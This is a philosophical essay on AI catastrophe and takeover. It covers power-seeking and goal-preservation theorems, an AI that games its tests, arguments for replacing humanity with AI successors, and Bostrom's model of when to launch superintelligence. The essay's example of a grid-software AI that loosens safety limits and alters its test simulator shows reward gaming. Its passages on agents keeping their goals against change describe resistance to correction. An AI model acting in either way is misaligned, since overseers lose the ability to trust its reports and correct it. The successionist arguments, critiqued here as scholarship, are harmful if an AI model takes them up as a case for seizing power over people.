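Gallow does find some biases when Sia has more than two options. She is somewhat more likely to choose acts with predictable results. In one example with three acts, she has a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable and a 29% chance of choosing the least predictable. She also tends to choose acts that leave her more choices later. If someone offers her ten different prizes, one a day, and she can take only one, there is a 10% chance that the first is her favourite, so she will probably wait.

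An agent that keeps its options open may still risk its life, though. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent that picked a plan at random and stuck to it would probably play. The biases can also conflict. There are more plans in which Sia gains power early, but those plans also tend to be less predictable. Gallow wrote to a reader of a draft of the paper that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the decision they were discussing. It is also unclear whether Sia would have more choices in a world without people, since other agents tend to force decisions on us.

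Sia also tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she can keep them and choose between A and B, or change them and certainly end up with A. If each of these three possible outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep her desires two times out of three. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, denies that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. But an agent deciding today whether to drop a goal can foresee that dropping it would mean achieving less of what it now wants, and that looks like a good reason to keep it.

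Turner has since added a warning about the theorems, which treat an agent's rewards as its goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that training with rewards shapes what a system does without necessarily making it want the rewards. An agent rewarded for eating pizza, for example, might come to seek pizza and not the reward. A note added in 2023 limits the argument to a common family of training methods. According to the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern replied that many other methods do produce systems that aim at reward. If Turner is right about the common methods, we can't infer what most trained AI systems will want from a proof about most reward functions.

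### How much a designer would have to explain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much an AI would need to know about its designer's preferences to avoid doing something terrible. In their model, the designer has complicated preferences about outcomes and gives the AI a simplified, fixed objective based only on outcomes. The AI understands its environment completely and finds the best possible way to satisfy that objective.

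One of their examples is an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards few outages and passing regular tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because safety equipment shuts part of the grid down when a sensor reading is too high. So the AI loosens the safety limits and alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Its record looks excellent until there is a huge blackout. An AI that did nothing, or acted at random, would probably have done little damage.

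Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by the designer's own preferences. They compare how well things go for the designer if the AI acts in ignorance with how well they go if it skilfully pursues an objective that has nothing to do with what she wants. They assume that skilful pursuit of an unrelated objective is much worse for her, and they set a safety threshold somewhere between the two. Their main theorem gives the least information about her preferences that the objective must contain for the result to reach the threshold:

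bits ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))]

Here v is the safety threshold, and u is roughly what the designer could expect from the unrelated objective, with an allowance for variation. The number p is the best chance a fully informed AI would have of bringing about any particular outcome chosen in advance. If p is small, many of the outcomes the designer likes will turn out to be impossible, and the objective has to cover many alternatives.

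If v is 0.5 and u is 0.01, the part in square brackets is about 2.3. With p at one in a billion, the designer needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is a manageable amount. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be hopelessly large. They suggest that specifying a single outcome in the software example might take terabytes, and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But an objective only has to pick out some acceptable outcome, which takes much less information if acceptable outcomes are common. The requirement therefore depends heavily on how rare acceptable outcomes are, which the theorem can't establish.

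The proof also assumes that the designer's opinions of different outcomes are unrelated. But someone who hates a blackout in Leeds will probably hate one in York. A further theorem allows for groups of outcomes that she values equally, but still treats her opinions of different groups as unrelated. People's preferences have more structure than this, and their writing contains a lot of information about that structure. It is an open question how much of that information ends up in an AI's objective after training.

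Marklund and colleagues also show that an AI with limited capabilities can be useful. Under a mild condition, however little the designer tells the AI, some objective and level of capability will leave her better off than ignorance would. Their result about catastrophe therefore applies to extremely capable systems, and it gives developers a reason to set capability thresholds. The result does not cover an AI that keeps learning what its designer wants.

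Unlike Turner's conjecture, this theorem doesn't require the AI to seek power. It also doesn't require the blackout to harm a wide range of agents. The catastrophe is real but value-specific, because the designer's preferences define it. The theorem assumes, rather than proves, that pursuing an unrelated goal would be disastrous for the designer. Gallow questions a similar assumption.

### How close this comes to an absolute threat

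An agent that was indifferent to every outcome would lose nothing if an asteroid hit the Earth, because its attainable utility would be the same before and after. Such an agent would have no reason to do anything, so it is a less serious example than the mother or the trout, but it shows that even an asteroid threatens only agents that care how things turn out.

Some agents that do care would gain from an asteroid strike. Andrew Jacob Sauer, another commenter on the post, observed that an asteroid would end all torture. If an agent's only goal were to end torture and it couldn't do so itself, the asteroid would be its best hope.

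Whether such agents are rare depends on how we count. Suppose an agent could bring about any of 999 outcomes, and the asteroid would produce a different one. If we choose the agent's goal at random, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it likes the asteroid's outcome best. But if half of all agents wanted above all to end suffering, that half might welcome the asteroid. Any claim about "almost every goal" therefore depends on a weighting of possible goals, and Dreamland shows how much that choice can matter.

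An AI takeover is less of a universal loss than an asteroid strike, because the AI gains. In the table, the figures for the mother and the trout might fall nearly to zero while the robot's rose to 100. A takeover would leave almost any agent in humanity's position worse off, whatever its goals, and almost any agent in the AI's position better off. Charlie Steiner, also in a comment, noted that an AI could avoid every objective catastrophe and still have reason to take power from humans. TurnTrout replied that he had not meant avoiding such catastrophes as a goal to give an AI. He also doesn't count it as a catastrophe if a powerful AI helps people get what they want.

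People don't need shared values to agree about who would lose. The farmer could already accept that draining the lake threatened the fish. A very widespread danger also gives people with different values a shared reason to prevent it. If an asteroid were about to destroy all life on Earth, Anna and Ben would both vote to deflect it, since Anna dreads human extinction and Ben cares about other animals. They wouldn't have to agree about whether the loss would be bad independently of anyone's standpoint. But if an AI threatened to wipe out humanity and leave the other animals unharmed, they would again be on opposite sides.

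## Whether being replaced by valuable AI would be a catastrophe

People who imagine an AI wiping out humanity often picture a machine with a pointless goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Suppose instead that the AI systems that replace humanity fall in love, write novels, argue about mathematics and enjoy their lives more than people ever did. Anna, who dreads human extinction, would have to decide whether she dreads the loss of human beings in particular or the loss of lives like theirs.

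Humanity could end voluntarily, with people ceasing to have children and the last of them dying comfortably in old age, or violently, with the AI killing everyone within a week. The AI might also lack consciousness, in which case it would behave as if it were happy but feel nothing, and nobody would enjoy the novels.

Successionists think that being replaced by sufficiently valuable AI would be acceptable or even good. The idea is older than the term "successionist", and *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024) traces it to the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988 and to Marvin Minsky in 1994.

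### Shiller's argument

The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that the good and decent thing for humanity to do would be to replace itself. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. It will be fairly easy to build them without our worst features, such as cruelty and ageing.
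3. When we can make later generations much better off without giving up much ourselves, we ought to, even if different beings come to exist as a result.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and artificial beings could get more well-being out of them than humans can.
5. So once we can build such beings, we should let humanity die out and leave them the resources.

Shiller takes the first two steps for granted and defends the third. Most people think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small economic gain, even though our choice would change who is born. Shiller sees no clear way to separate this judgment from his principle. He thinks that if we have reason not to make the future worse, we also have reason to make it better.

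He rules out force and suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the final humans would have one another and their artificial descendants for company. He leaves open whether we have a duty to do this, and does not think anyone should be barred from having natural children.

That last concession makes extinction unlikely. If only one person in a thousand went on having children, that would still be about eight million people, far more than the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to survive, which estimates put at between about 150 and 40,000. Shiller also says we could keep a small number of humans for the sake of diversity. So even if his argument works, it may support only a world with many AIs and far fewer humans, which Anna might find much easier to accept.

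It is also unclear that being replaced would harm us only slightly. Shiller thinks mainly of the last generation's comfort, but the philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that valuing something involves wanting it to last. People who love choirs, jokes or family dinners usually hope that these will continue after they die. G. A. Cohen made a related point about things that already exist. If you own a good painting, you can reasonably refuse to let someone burn it and give you a slightly better one. Shiller could answer that our AI successors would be much better than us, and that a large enough improvement can justify a loss.

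Some critics doubt that we know what a replacement for humanity would need to reproduce. Suppose a developer offers to replace a wood with plastic trees, and promises to add anything you say you would miss, such as the smell or the beetles. You might suspect that you would never finish the list. A successionist can reply that plastic trees are an unfair example, because a better wood would have bigger trees and more species. Still, anyone who wants to replace humanity needs more confidence in the list than someone who only wants to add AI to the world.

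In a footnote, Shiller says it is about as plausible that we should replace all other animals too, because wild animals suffer so much. Ben would welcome human extinction for the animals' sake, so he might have reservations about an argument for replacing them as well.

### The worthy successor

In September 2025, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella held an invitation-only symposium in New York about creating a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and wrote about it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella told the audience that they could "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions". He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further, we should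 let it.

Faggella also interviews scientists and AI researchers about which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future", a phrase from the notes to The Trajectory's *Richard Ngo*. One guest was the British cosmologist Martin Rees, and the full title of that interview, The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*, includes the words "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

Some people at the symposium disagreed with Faggella. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Some guests hoped that people would merge with AI and so survive in some form. A biologist among them expected that only a select group would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI learned from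 human writing and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

This reason is different from Faggella's and weaker. A library preserves human writing too, but nobody would think humanity had survived if only its libraries remained. If consciousness is what matters, an AI's training on our books doesn't show that it is conscious.

Samuel reports that these views are becoming influential. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, though they may have come out of curiosity. She also mentions that in 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism in 2022. The movement calls for building advanced AI as fast as possible and, in his words, has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

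Samuel's own reply is that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to us. If she is right, it makes no sense to be content with extinction "on the cosmic level". But her reply favours humans less than it seems to, because once conscious AIs existed, their lives would be valuable to them, just as ours are to us.

### Going extinct and being extinct

In 2025, Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, classified views on extinction using the difference between going extinct, which is a process, and being extinct, which is the state that follows. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process causes suffering or cuts lives short. On further-loss views, it is also bad that humanity is gone, for example because billions of happy people will never live. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity were gone, perhaps because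 human life contains so much suffering or because people do so much damage to nature.

Torres finds that almost everyone, whichever of these views they hold, accepts that involuntary early death is bad. So hardly anyone defends a violent end to humanity for its own sake. David Benatar, a pro-extinctionist philosopher, thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, but he would accept human extinction only if it happened because people stopped having children. An exception is the Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe group that has called for someone to exterminate humanity with engineered germs.

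In most of Torres's discussion, the AI that replaces us has no moral value. If it does have value, people with further-loss views may disagree. Someone who regrets the lost happiness could accept happy AIs as a replacement, and someone who regrets our unfinished physics could accept an AI that finishes it. But an AI could make up for the loss of human singing or human friendship only by having its own.

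The table applies three of the accounts of threat to the four versions of the ending. The impersonal column assumes the total view. The last column compares two judges, one who cares about humanity for its own sake and one who cares only about how much happy consciousness there is.

| Version | Impersonal account | Interest account | Observer-relative account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, conscious AI | A gain, if the AIs have enough well-being | Little threat to anyone | A threat for the first judge, perhaps an opportunity for the second |
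| Voluntary, AI that feels nothing | A vast loss | Little threat to anyone | A threat for both |
| Violent, conscious AI | Perhaps still a gain overall | A grave threat to everyone alive | A threat for the first judge, perhaps an opportunity for the second |
| Violent, AI that feels nothing | A vast loss | A grave threat to everyone alive | A threat for both |

On the total view, it hardly matters whether humanity's end is violent. If the AI civilisation contained as much well-being as humanity's future in the earlier example, killing all eight billion people would reduce the total by only about 0.004%, which a very slightly happier civilisation would make up for. Many people will take this as a reason to reject the total view, or at least to add that nobody may kill people to produce a better total.

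On the interest account, the violence matters a great deal, but the AI's consciousness doesn't affect what the dead have lost. Never creating the AIs wouldn't harm them either, because there would be nobody to be worse off. The voluntary version may still pose more than "little threat". Torres thinks the last generation could feel a despair that no ordinary disaster would cause, because nobody could truthfully comfort them by saying that it's not the end of the world. The ending might also only look voluntary, if an AI used deception to talk people out of having children.

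The intrinsic account can't distinguish violent replacement from voluntary replacement, since an AI that never harms anybody could be just as capable of killing everyone. The constructivist account has a worse problem. After a violent takeover, the only community left would be the AI's, and even if it celebrated the takeover, the people killed would still have faced a threat.

The word "extinction" is ambiguous. Bostrom writes of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which an AI could continue after killing every human being. Greaves also allows that replacement need not be an existential catastrophe. Two people can therefore agree that we must prevent human extinction when one means the death of all human beings and the other means the end of Earth-originating intelligent life.

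### Whether the AI feels anything

The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça have proposed AI successors as insurance against human extinction. They don't want AI to replace us, but if a pandemic or runaway climate change were about to kill everyone, they would want something to carry on. The alternative to AI successors would then be an empty planet, and conscious AIs might be a great improvement on that even if they might be a poor replacement for a flourishing humanity.

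Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow that these successors might have no experiences. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their proposal, argues that a world of such successors may have little value. Suppose a doctor offers you extra decades of life, but you would spend them unaware of anything you do, like a sleepwalker. You might become a brilliant pianist or finish a long novel, but neither you nor anyone else would consciously hear or read the result. The commentary predicts that few of us would accept the offer.

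Some philosophers believe that knowledge, achievement and satisfied desires are good for us apart from how they feel. They could say that an AI without experiences might have some of these goods. But someone can think that an achievement adds value to a conscious life without thinking that it would have much value if nothing were conscious. An unconscious AI could still be valuable as a means if it created beings who could feel.

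Uncertainty about consciousness is a reason for caution even on the total view. Suppose the human future is worth 100, the AI future is worth 150 if the AIs are conscious, and it is worth nothing if they aren't. Let q be the probability that they are conscious. Replacement has the higher expected value only if

150 × q > 100

so q has to be more than two thirds. A person with no special loyalty to humans, who thinks the AIs are as likely as not to be conscious, should therefore refuse. Shiller himself calls it a very reasonable position that we could never know whether we had created an artificial mind.

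In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked when it would be a good outcome if we failed to align AI with what people want and it pursued its own goals across the universe. He distinguished whether an AI can suffer or be happy from whether we would be glad to see its goals achieved. A conscious AI might use every star to make something worthless, and an AI with no feelings might fill the galaxy with happy people. Christiano thought an AI's goals matter much more for the long-run future than its own experiences do. He worried that people who rightly wanted to treat AI kindly would conclude that it should do whatever it liked.

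Christiano called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the universe than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction is worth nothing, a good successor has to be worth more than 90. He was very unsure how many AIs would qualify. He guessed that unaligned AI would recover about a quarter of the value we would lose by failing to align it, but said more thought could move this figure to zero or above 90%.

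People who are hopeful about AI successors tend to compare these successors with children. Christiano thought it just as accurate to compare them with companies, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through space while maximising something like profit. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* is more hopeful and suggests that people who expect unaligned AI to be worthless are often picturing a paperclip maximiser. That may explain their expectation, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

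Christiano preferred to build an aligned AI first, even if a particular unaligned AI would probably be a good successor. People could then take their time deciding whether to hand over control, which would be hard to take back. This is a strong reply to Faggella and Shiller because it doesn't require anybody to value humans more than AIs.

### Whether a smarter being would be a better one

Some successionists expect AI to become morally wiser than we are, and so think it would be wrong to keep it under our control. The hope might rest on an argument like this:

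1. There are truths about what is good and right.
2. A being much more intelligent than us would discover them.
3. Having discovered them, it would act on them.
4. If it acted on them, we would have nothing to fear.

The orthogonality thesis casts doubt on the third step. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, describes it as the claim that various levels of intelligence are compatible with more or less any goals. "Intelligence" here means skill at choosing effective means to one's ends. A chess program can become far better at chess without evaluating whether something else is more worthwhile to do. Sauchelli therefore distinguishes superintelligence from "superwisdom".

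The thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely. It doesn't imply that most AIs will have terrible goals, and engineers don't choose an AI's goals at random. But it does mean that we can't infer from a system's cleverness that it is good.

Someone who believes in moral truth can accept all this. A skilled torturer knows that pain is bad for his victim and uses that knowledge. Whether knowing the moral truth would move an AI to act depends partly on what reasons are, which Julian Savulescu and Bernard Williams disagree about. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, sets out the dispute and defends Williams. For Savulescu, the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve it, whatever we want. If he is right, an AI could have an excellent reason not to hurt us and still ignore it, as many people ignore their reasons to exercise. Williams thought that you have a reason to do something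 only if sound reasoning could lead you to it from motives you already have, including your loyalties and emotional habits. On his view, an AI with no suitable motives would have no reason to spare us, however long it thought.

Smith's theory of value gives more grounds for hope, because it implies that a reasonable person who judges an act wrong will tend to be motivated to avoid it. But an AI could be very good at getting what it wants without being reasonable in this sense. It could also predict what moral philosophers would say about killing without making any moral judgement of its own, much as an atheist can learn what a religion forbids.

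People have given up slavery and many other cruelties partly by arguing about them, which gives defenders of moral convergence some evidence that reasoning improves morals. However, the people who argued could already feel sympathy and had to live with one another, and an AI might not start with either advantage.

The fourth step is no more secure. If Shiller is right about morality, an AI that followed the moral truth would aim to have something better replace humans. If the total view is the whole truth, it might even kill us rather than wait for us to die of old age. Realism about value gives us no protection until we know which values are the real ones. An AI could also be safe without any moral insight, just as a good sheepdog protects lambs without a theory of why they matter.

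### Loyalty to humanity

Williams would also have rejected the first step, at least if the truths in question concern what matters from no particular point of view. In *The Human Prejudice*, he argues that there is no cosmic point of view from which human beings could be important or unimportant. We rush to save people from a burning building because humans are "more important to us", which he finds hardly surprising, and we need not also think that they matter more to the universe.

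Critics such as Peter Singer call this preference speciesism and compare it with racism. Williams answers that racists made false claims about intelligence or character when they had to justify themselves, whereas "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason without further support. Savulescu objects that a racist could appeal to race in the same way. That seems right, and Grau points out that Williams never claimed the difference proved his case.

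Williams has a better argument against critics who base moral importance on qualities such as rationality and self-awareness instead of on being human. If these qualities matter only because we value them, he says, then valuing them is no better founded than valuing human beings. If they are supposed to matter whether or not we value them, his critics are imagining that the universe itself values these qualities.

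But if an AI can suffer, its suffering is bad for it, whether or not that suffering matters to us or to the universe. Williams agrees that we should be concerned about suffering in other species, and calls this concern part of a humane outlook. His argument allows us to care more about humans, but doesn't specify how much more.

Williams tests loyalty to humanity by imagining visitors from another planet who are kind, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some other peculiarities. Williams expects people to divide into collaborators and resisters, with the resisters calling on everyone to defend humanity. He thinks we would understand that appeal at once, because loyalty to our species is an ethical idea we already have. If visitors ever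 threatened us, he thought, the only question left might be "Which side are you on?", as quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011).

Singer replied that he would be on the side that does what is right, even in the far-fetched case where a fair and well-informed judge decided that our species had to go. Savulescu thinks we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line, though he also says that self-interest could justify resistance. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams asked whether resistance could be morally justified. The interest account provides one way to justify it without relying on loyalty to a species, because the visitors would be interfering with particular people who had not agreed to it.

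Loyalty to humanity also raises the question of who is included. Savulescu imagines discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon. He thinks we wouldn't much mind, and concludes that species doesn't matter. Grau agrees that we wouldn't mind, but says this is because we would still think of them as human in the everyday sense. If Grau is right, someone loyal to humanity might come to include some AIs in the group they are loyal to.

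Sauchelli connects this with a dispute about what we are. On one view, each of us is a living animal of the species *Homo sapiens*, so an AI could never be one of us. On another, each of us is a mind, and our minds might have more in common with some machines than with a human body whose brain no longer works. He also imagines distant descendants who belong to a new species but still speak some of our languages and enjoy much of our culture. Many people would say we had survived in them. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* describes an even milder case, a "benign" extinction in which the same individuals live on as posthumans.

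### People who have not agreed

Williams's visitors don't kill anybody, and an AI could likewise take over every important decision while leaving people healthy, rich and entertained. Whether this would threaten them depends on whether having a say in one's own life is part of living well or only a way of getting other things. Someone who thinks control matters only for its results should welcome a sufficiently wise ruler, human or machine. The case of the widower with the AI companion raised the same question about friendship.

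Whether or not replacement would be a catastrophe, a company that deliberately built our successor would be choosing for about eight billion people. Even if 99% of them agreed to step aside, 80 million would still refuse. Shiller's rule against force protects those who refuse, but Faggella's question about the flame doesn't address them. A successor that was worthy in every other way might still have taken power from people who wanted to keep it.

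### Where the disagreement lies

Better evidence about consciousness would settle some of these disputes. If scientists could show that a particular AI felt nothing, it would not meet Rees's condition, and most of Shiller's argument would no longer apply to it. If they showed that it was conscious, Suleyman would have to revise his view that AIs can't suffer. But Samuel could accept the finding and still object to replacement.

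Suppose everyone agrees that the AIs would be conscious and happier than we are. A person who thinks that only existing people count has no reason to create them. Someone who accepts the total view has a very strong reason, though creating them somewhere else might satisfy it. They disagree about whether the possibility of a good life is a reason to create that life, and no brain scan or test of a machine will help resolve that disagreement.

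Now suppose Singer and Williams also agree that the world would contain more value with AIs in our place. Singer would say that we should then step aside, and Williams would say that we may still take our own side. Their dispute is about partiality, like Kimbo's choice between saving his daughter and saving two children he doesn't know. Kimbo knows that saving the two children would save more lives, but many people think he may save his daughter anyway.

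The comparison helps Williams only up to a point. Kimbo's daughter is already alive, and he loves her. In the violent version, billions of people are in her position. In the voluntary version, everyone who could have been in her position has died of old age by the time humanity ends, and the children Anna wants to save have never existed.

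## How the choice of account changes the priority of AI risk

How much anyone should spend on preventing extinction depends greatly on whether children who have never existed count. Suppose a foundation can afford only one of two programmes. A malaria programme would save a million children, each of whom would live another 60 years. An AI safety programme would lower the chance that AI wipes out humanity by 0.01 percentage points. Everyone at the foundation accepts these figures.

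If only people already alive count, the malaria programme is better. It saves 60 million years of life, while the AI programme saves 32 million, which is 0.01% of the 320 billion years that living people lost in the earlier example of a disaster that wiped out humanity. But that disaster also prevented 8,000 trillion years of life for people not yet born. If those years count too, the AI programme saves 800 billion years, more than 13,000 times as many as the malaria programme.

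Opinions about the value of AI successors can also change which risk takes priority. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, records one speaker who thought extinction from AI would be less bad than extinction from a biological disaster. The speaker argued that a biological disaster would kill everything on Earth, and that the planet has too little time left to produce anything more meaningful. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1% from a pandemic and 1.5% from AI, and that the AI left behind would be worth half as much as humanity's future. The expected loss is then 1% of that future's value from the pandemic and 0.75% from AI. Anyone who counts only the people who would die should still worry more about AI, because it is more likely to cause extinction.

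### Surgery or Russian roulette

People who want to stop the development of very powerful AI sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead compares it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might find cures for ageing and most diseases. Bostrom asks how much risk people alive today should accept for a chance of much longer lives, and leaves future generations out of the calculation.

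He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, because global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median person is a little over 30. If medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% of people would die each year, and life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Launching it now, instead of never, raises life expectancy if

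(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

So a person who wanted only to maximise her expected years of life should accept almost any risk short of certain death. This result depends heavily on the figure of 1,400. If AI added only 20 years, she would be comparing 60 years with 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or one third. If life after AI were also twice as good, each later year would count double and the highest acceptable risk would rise to two thirds.

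The average also hides differences between people. Suppose AI would add 20 years to everyone's life but has a 50% chance of killing everyone. Launching it would raise a woman's expected remaining life from 10 years to 15, but lower her grandson's from 60 to 40. On the interest account, the launch is an opportunity for her and a threat to him. Bostrom likewise concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable and secure. He adds that the best date for the world as a whole is probably earlier if we give extra weight to the worst off.

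Few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the years they have left. Bostrom allows for this by supposing that each extra year matters less than the one before, so that the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74, a figure based on studies in health economics. This lowers the threshold only from 97% to about 93% in the choice between launching now and never launching.

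Discounting makes a bigger difference. Some people care less about a year of life the further away it is. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an expected 40 years are worth about 18.2 years at today's value, and an expected 1,400 years are worth only about 32.6. The highest acceptable risk is then 44%. Two people who agree about the medicine and the danger can therefore disagree about whether to launch because one is more patient.

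### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between launching superintelligence today and giving it up for ever. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, though more people die of other causes in the meantime. Bostrom works out the delay that gives living people the most expected years:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + d + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of extinction if the launch happened today, and d is the discount rate. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. The speed of safety progress is r, which equals −ln(1 − g) if researchers remove a fraction g of the remaining risk each year. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people do best by launching immediately.

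With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these delays:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay without discounting | Best delay with a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 29 years |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 15.3 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

A short wait is enough when safety improves very quickly, but when it improves very slowly, people who don't discount gain too little from waiting to make up for the deaths in the meantime. In the 5% row, the risk at the best launch date is still 32% without discounting and 23% with it. Discounting usually favours a later launch because it reduces the value of a very long life. But if life after AI were much better than life now, discounting could favour an earlier launch, since impatient people would want the better life sooner.

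Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after researchers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study that system directly. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards that point and pausing before full deployment, often for some months or a few years. Ideally, the length of the pause would depend on how the system did in tests. He also warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to less cooperative countries or into secret military programmes, or could become a permanent ban.

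### Counting everyone who could ever live

In 2003 Bostrom did a similar calculation that included everyone who might ever live. He estimated that the stars in our local supercluster of galaxies could support about 10²³ people, and that each second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Even so, reducing the risk of losing that future matters more than settling it sooner, because galaxies last for billions of years and our choices are likely to speed up or slow down settlement by only years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, 1% of it is 10 million years, so lowering the chance of losing it all by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years.

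The same reasoning changes the 5% row of the table. With a starting risk of 50%, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points, which saves an expected 25 million years of a billion-year future and uses up only one. The best delay is then about 330 years, when the risk has fallen to about 1 in 50 million, assuming nothing else could destroy humanity while it waits. If other dangers had a 0.1% chance of doing so each year, the best delay would be about 64 years, far longer than the 8.8 years that would be best for people alive today.

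Bostrom could reach such different conclusions without changing his mind about the dangers of AI. He already thought in 2003 that people who gave no weight to lives that might never begin would have to balance safety against speed, because they might die of old age before the benefits arrived.

### What life-years leave out

Bostrom writes that his 2026 analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about AI risk, criticises the paper in *Full speed ahead!* He thinks the disclaimer lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion while policymakers act on it. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon may think an operation would add years to a patient's life, but the patient still has to agree to it. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anybody built superintelligence.

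When another reader raised a similar point about the surgery comparison, Bostrom replied that working out the trade-offs can help people decide, whoever ought to have the final say. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not give a company permission to act on the result. Even a majority could not consent for the grandson who would lose 20 expected years.

Häggström also doubts that most people care so much about living longer. He expects that an ordinary person, if asked, would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, not a survey result, but it points to a gap in the calculation, which measures people's interests mainly in healthy years.

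Other readers pointed out that people also want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting, while concern for elderly parents favours hurrying. He thought AI could help people understand the world, much of which is already mysterious to them. But he accepted that the desire for the world not to end would need a separate analysis.

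That desire can be included without counting anyone unborn. Suppose each living person cares about humanity's survival as much as about another k years of their own life, and that humanity would certainly survive without superintelligence. The condition becomes

(1 − x) × (1,400 + k) > 40 + k

If k is 1,000, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 57%. So a person can hold that threats must affect somebody who exists and still have a strong reason to fear extinction. The size of k is harder to determine. One critic thought that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive stayed happy. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations, and often leave those generations large debts. Both observations can be true, since people can care about the future and still care much more about the present.

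Death might also not be the worst outcome, and this objection doesn't depend on the interests of future generations. A few powerful people might use superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of misery, with each year as bad as an ordinary year is good, the highest acceptable risk would be only about 49%.

Some of the strongest criticism concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. A reader noticed that the simple calculation then gives the same result for a 97% chance that everybody dies and for the certain death of 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second plan monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom replied that a risk isn't acceptable merely because it raises life expectancy,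 and that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress. He thereby concedes that a sum of expected years leaves out much of what makes a threat serious.

### One project, three verdicts

The following table describes a hypothetical AI project. Everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is and what it would be like. Humanity's future without the project is worth 100 on the total view, and it contains 20 units of suffering. For simplicity, the deaths are painless and the figures leave out animals.

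| Outcome | Chance | Total well-being | Years left for each living person | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and the AI feels nothing | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone dies and conscious AIs replace us | 10% | 150 | 0 | 100 |
| People live much longer | 60% | 100 | 100 | 15 |
| Nothing much changes | 20% | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| **Average with the project** | | **95** | **68** | **23** |
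| **Without the project** | | **100** | **40** | **20** |

On the impersonal account, combined with the total view, the project is a threat of 5. The longer lives hardly matter, because an extra 60 years for eight billion people would add only about 0.006% to humanity's future. The value of the successors has a much larger effect. If they were worth more than 200 instead of 150, the project would become an opportunity, even though just as many people would die.

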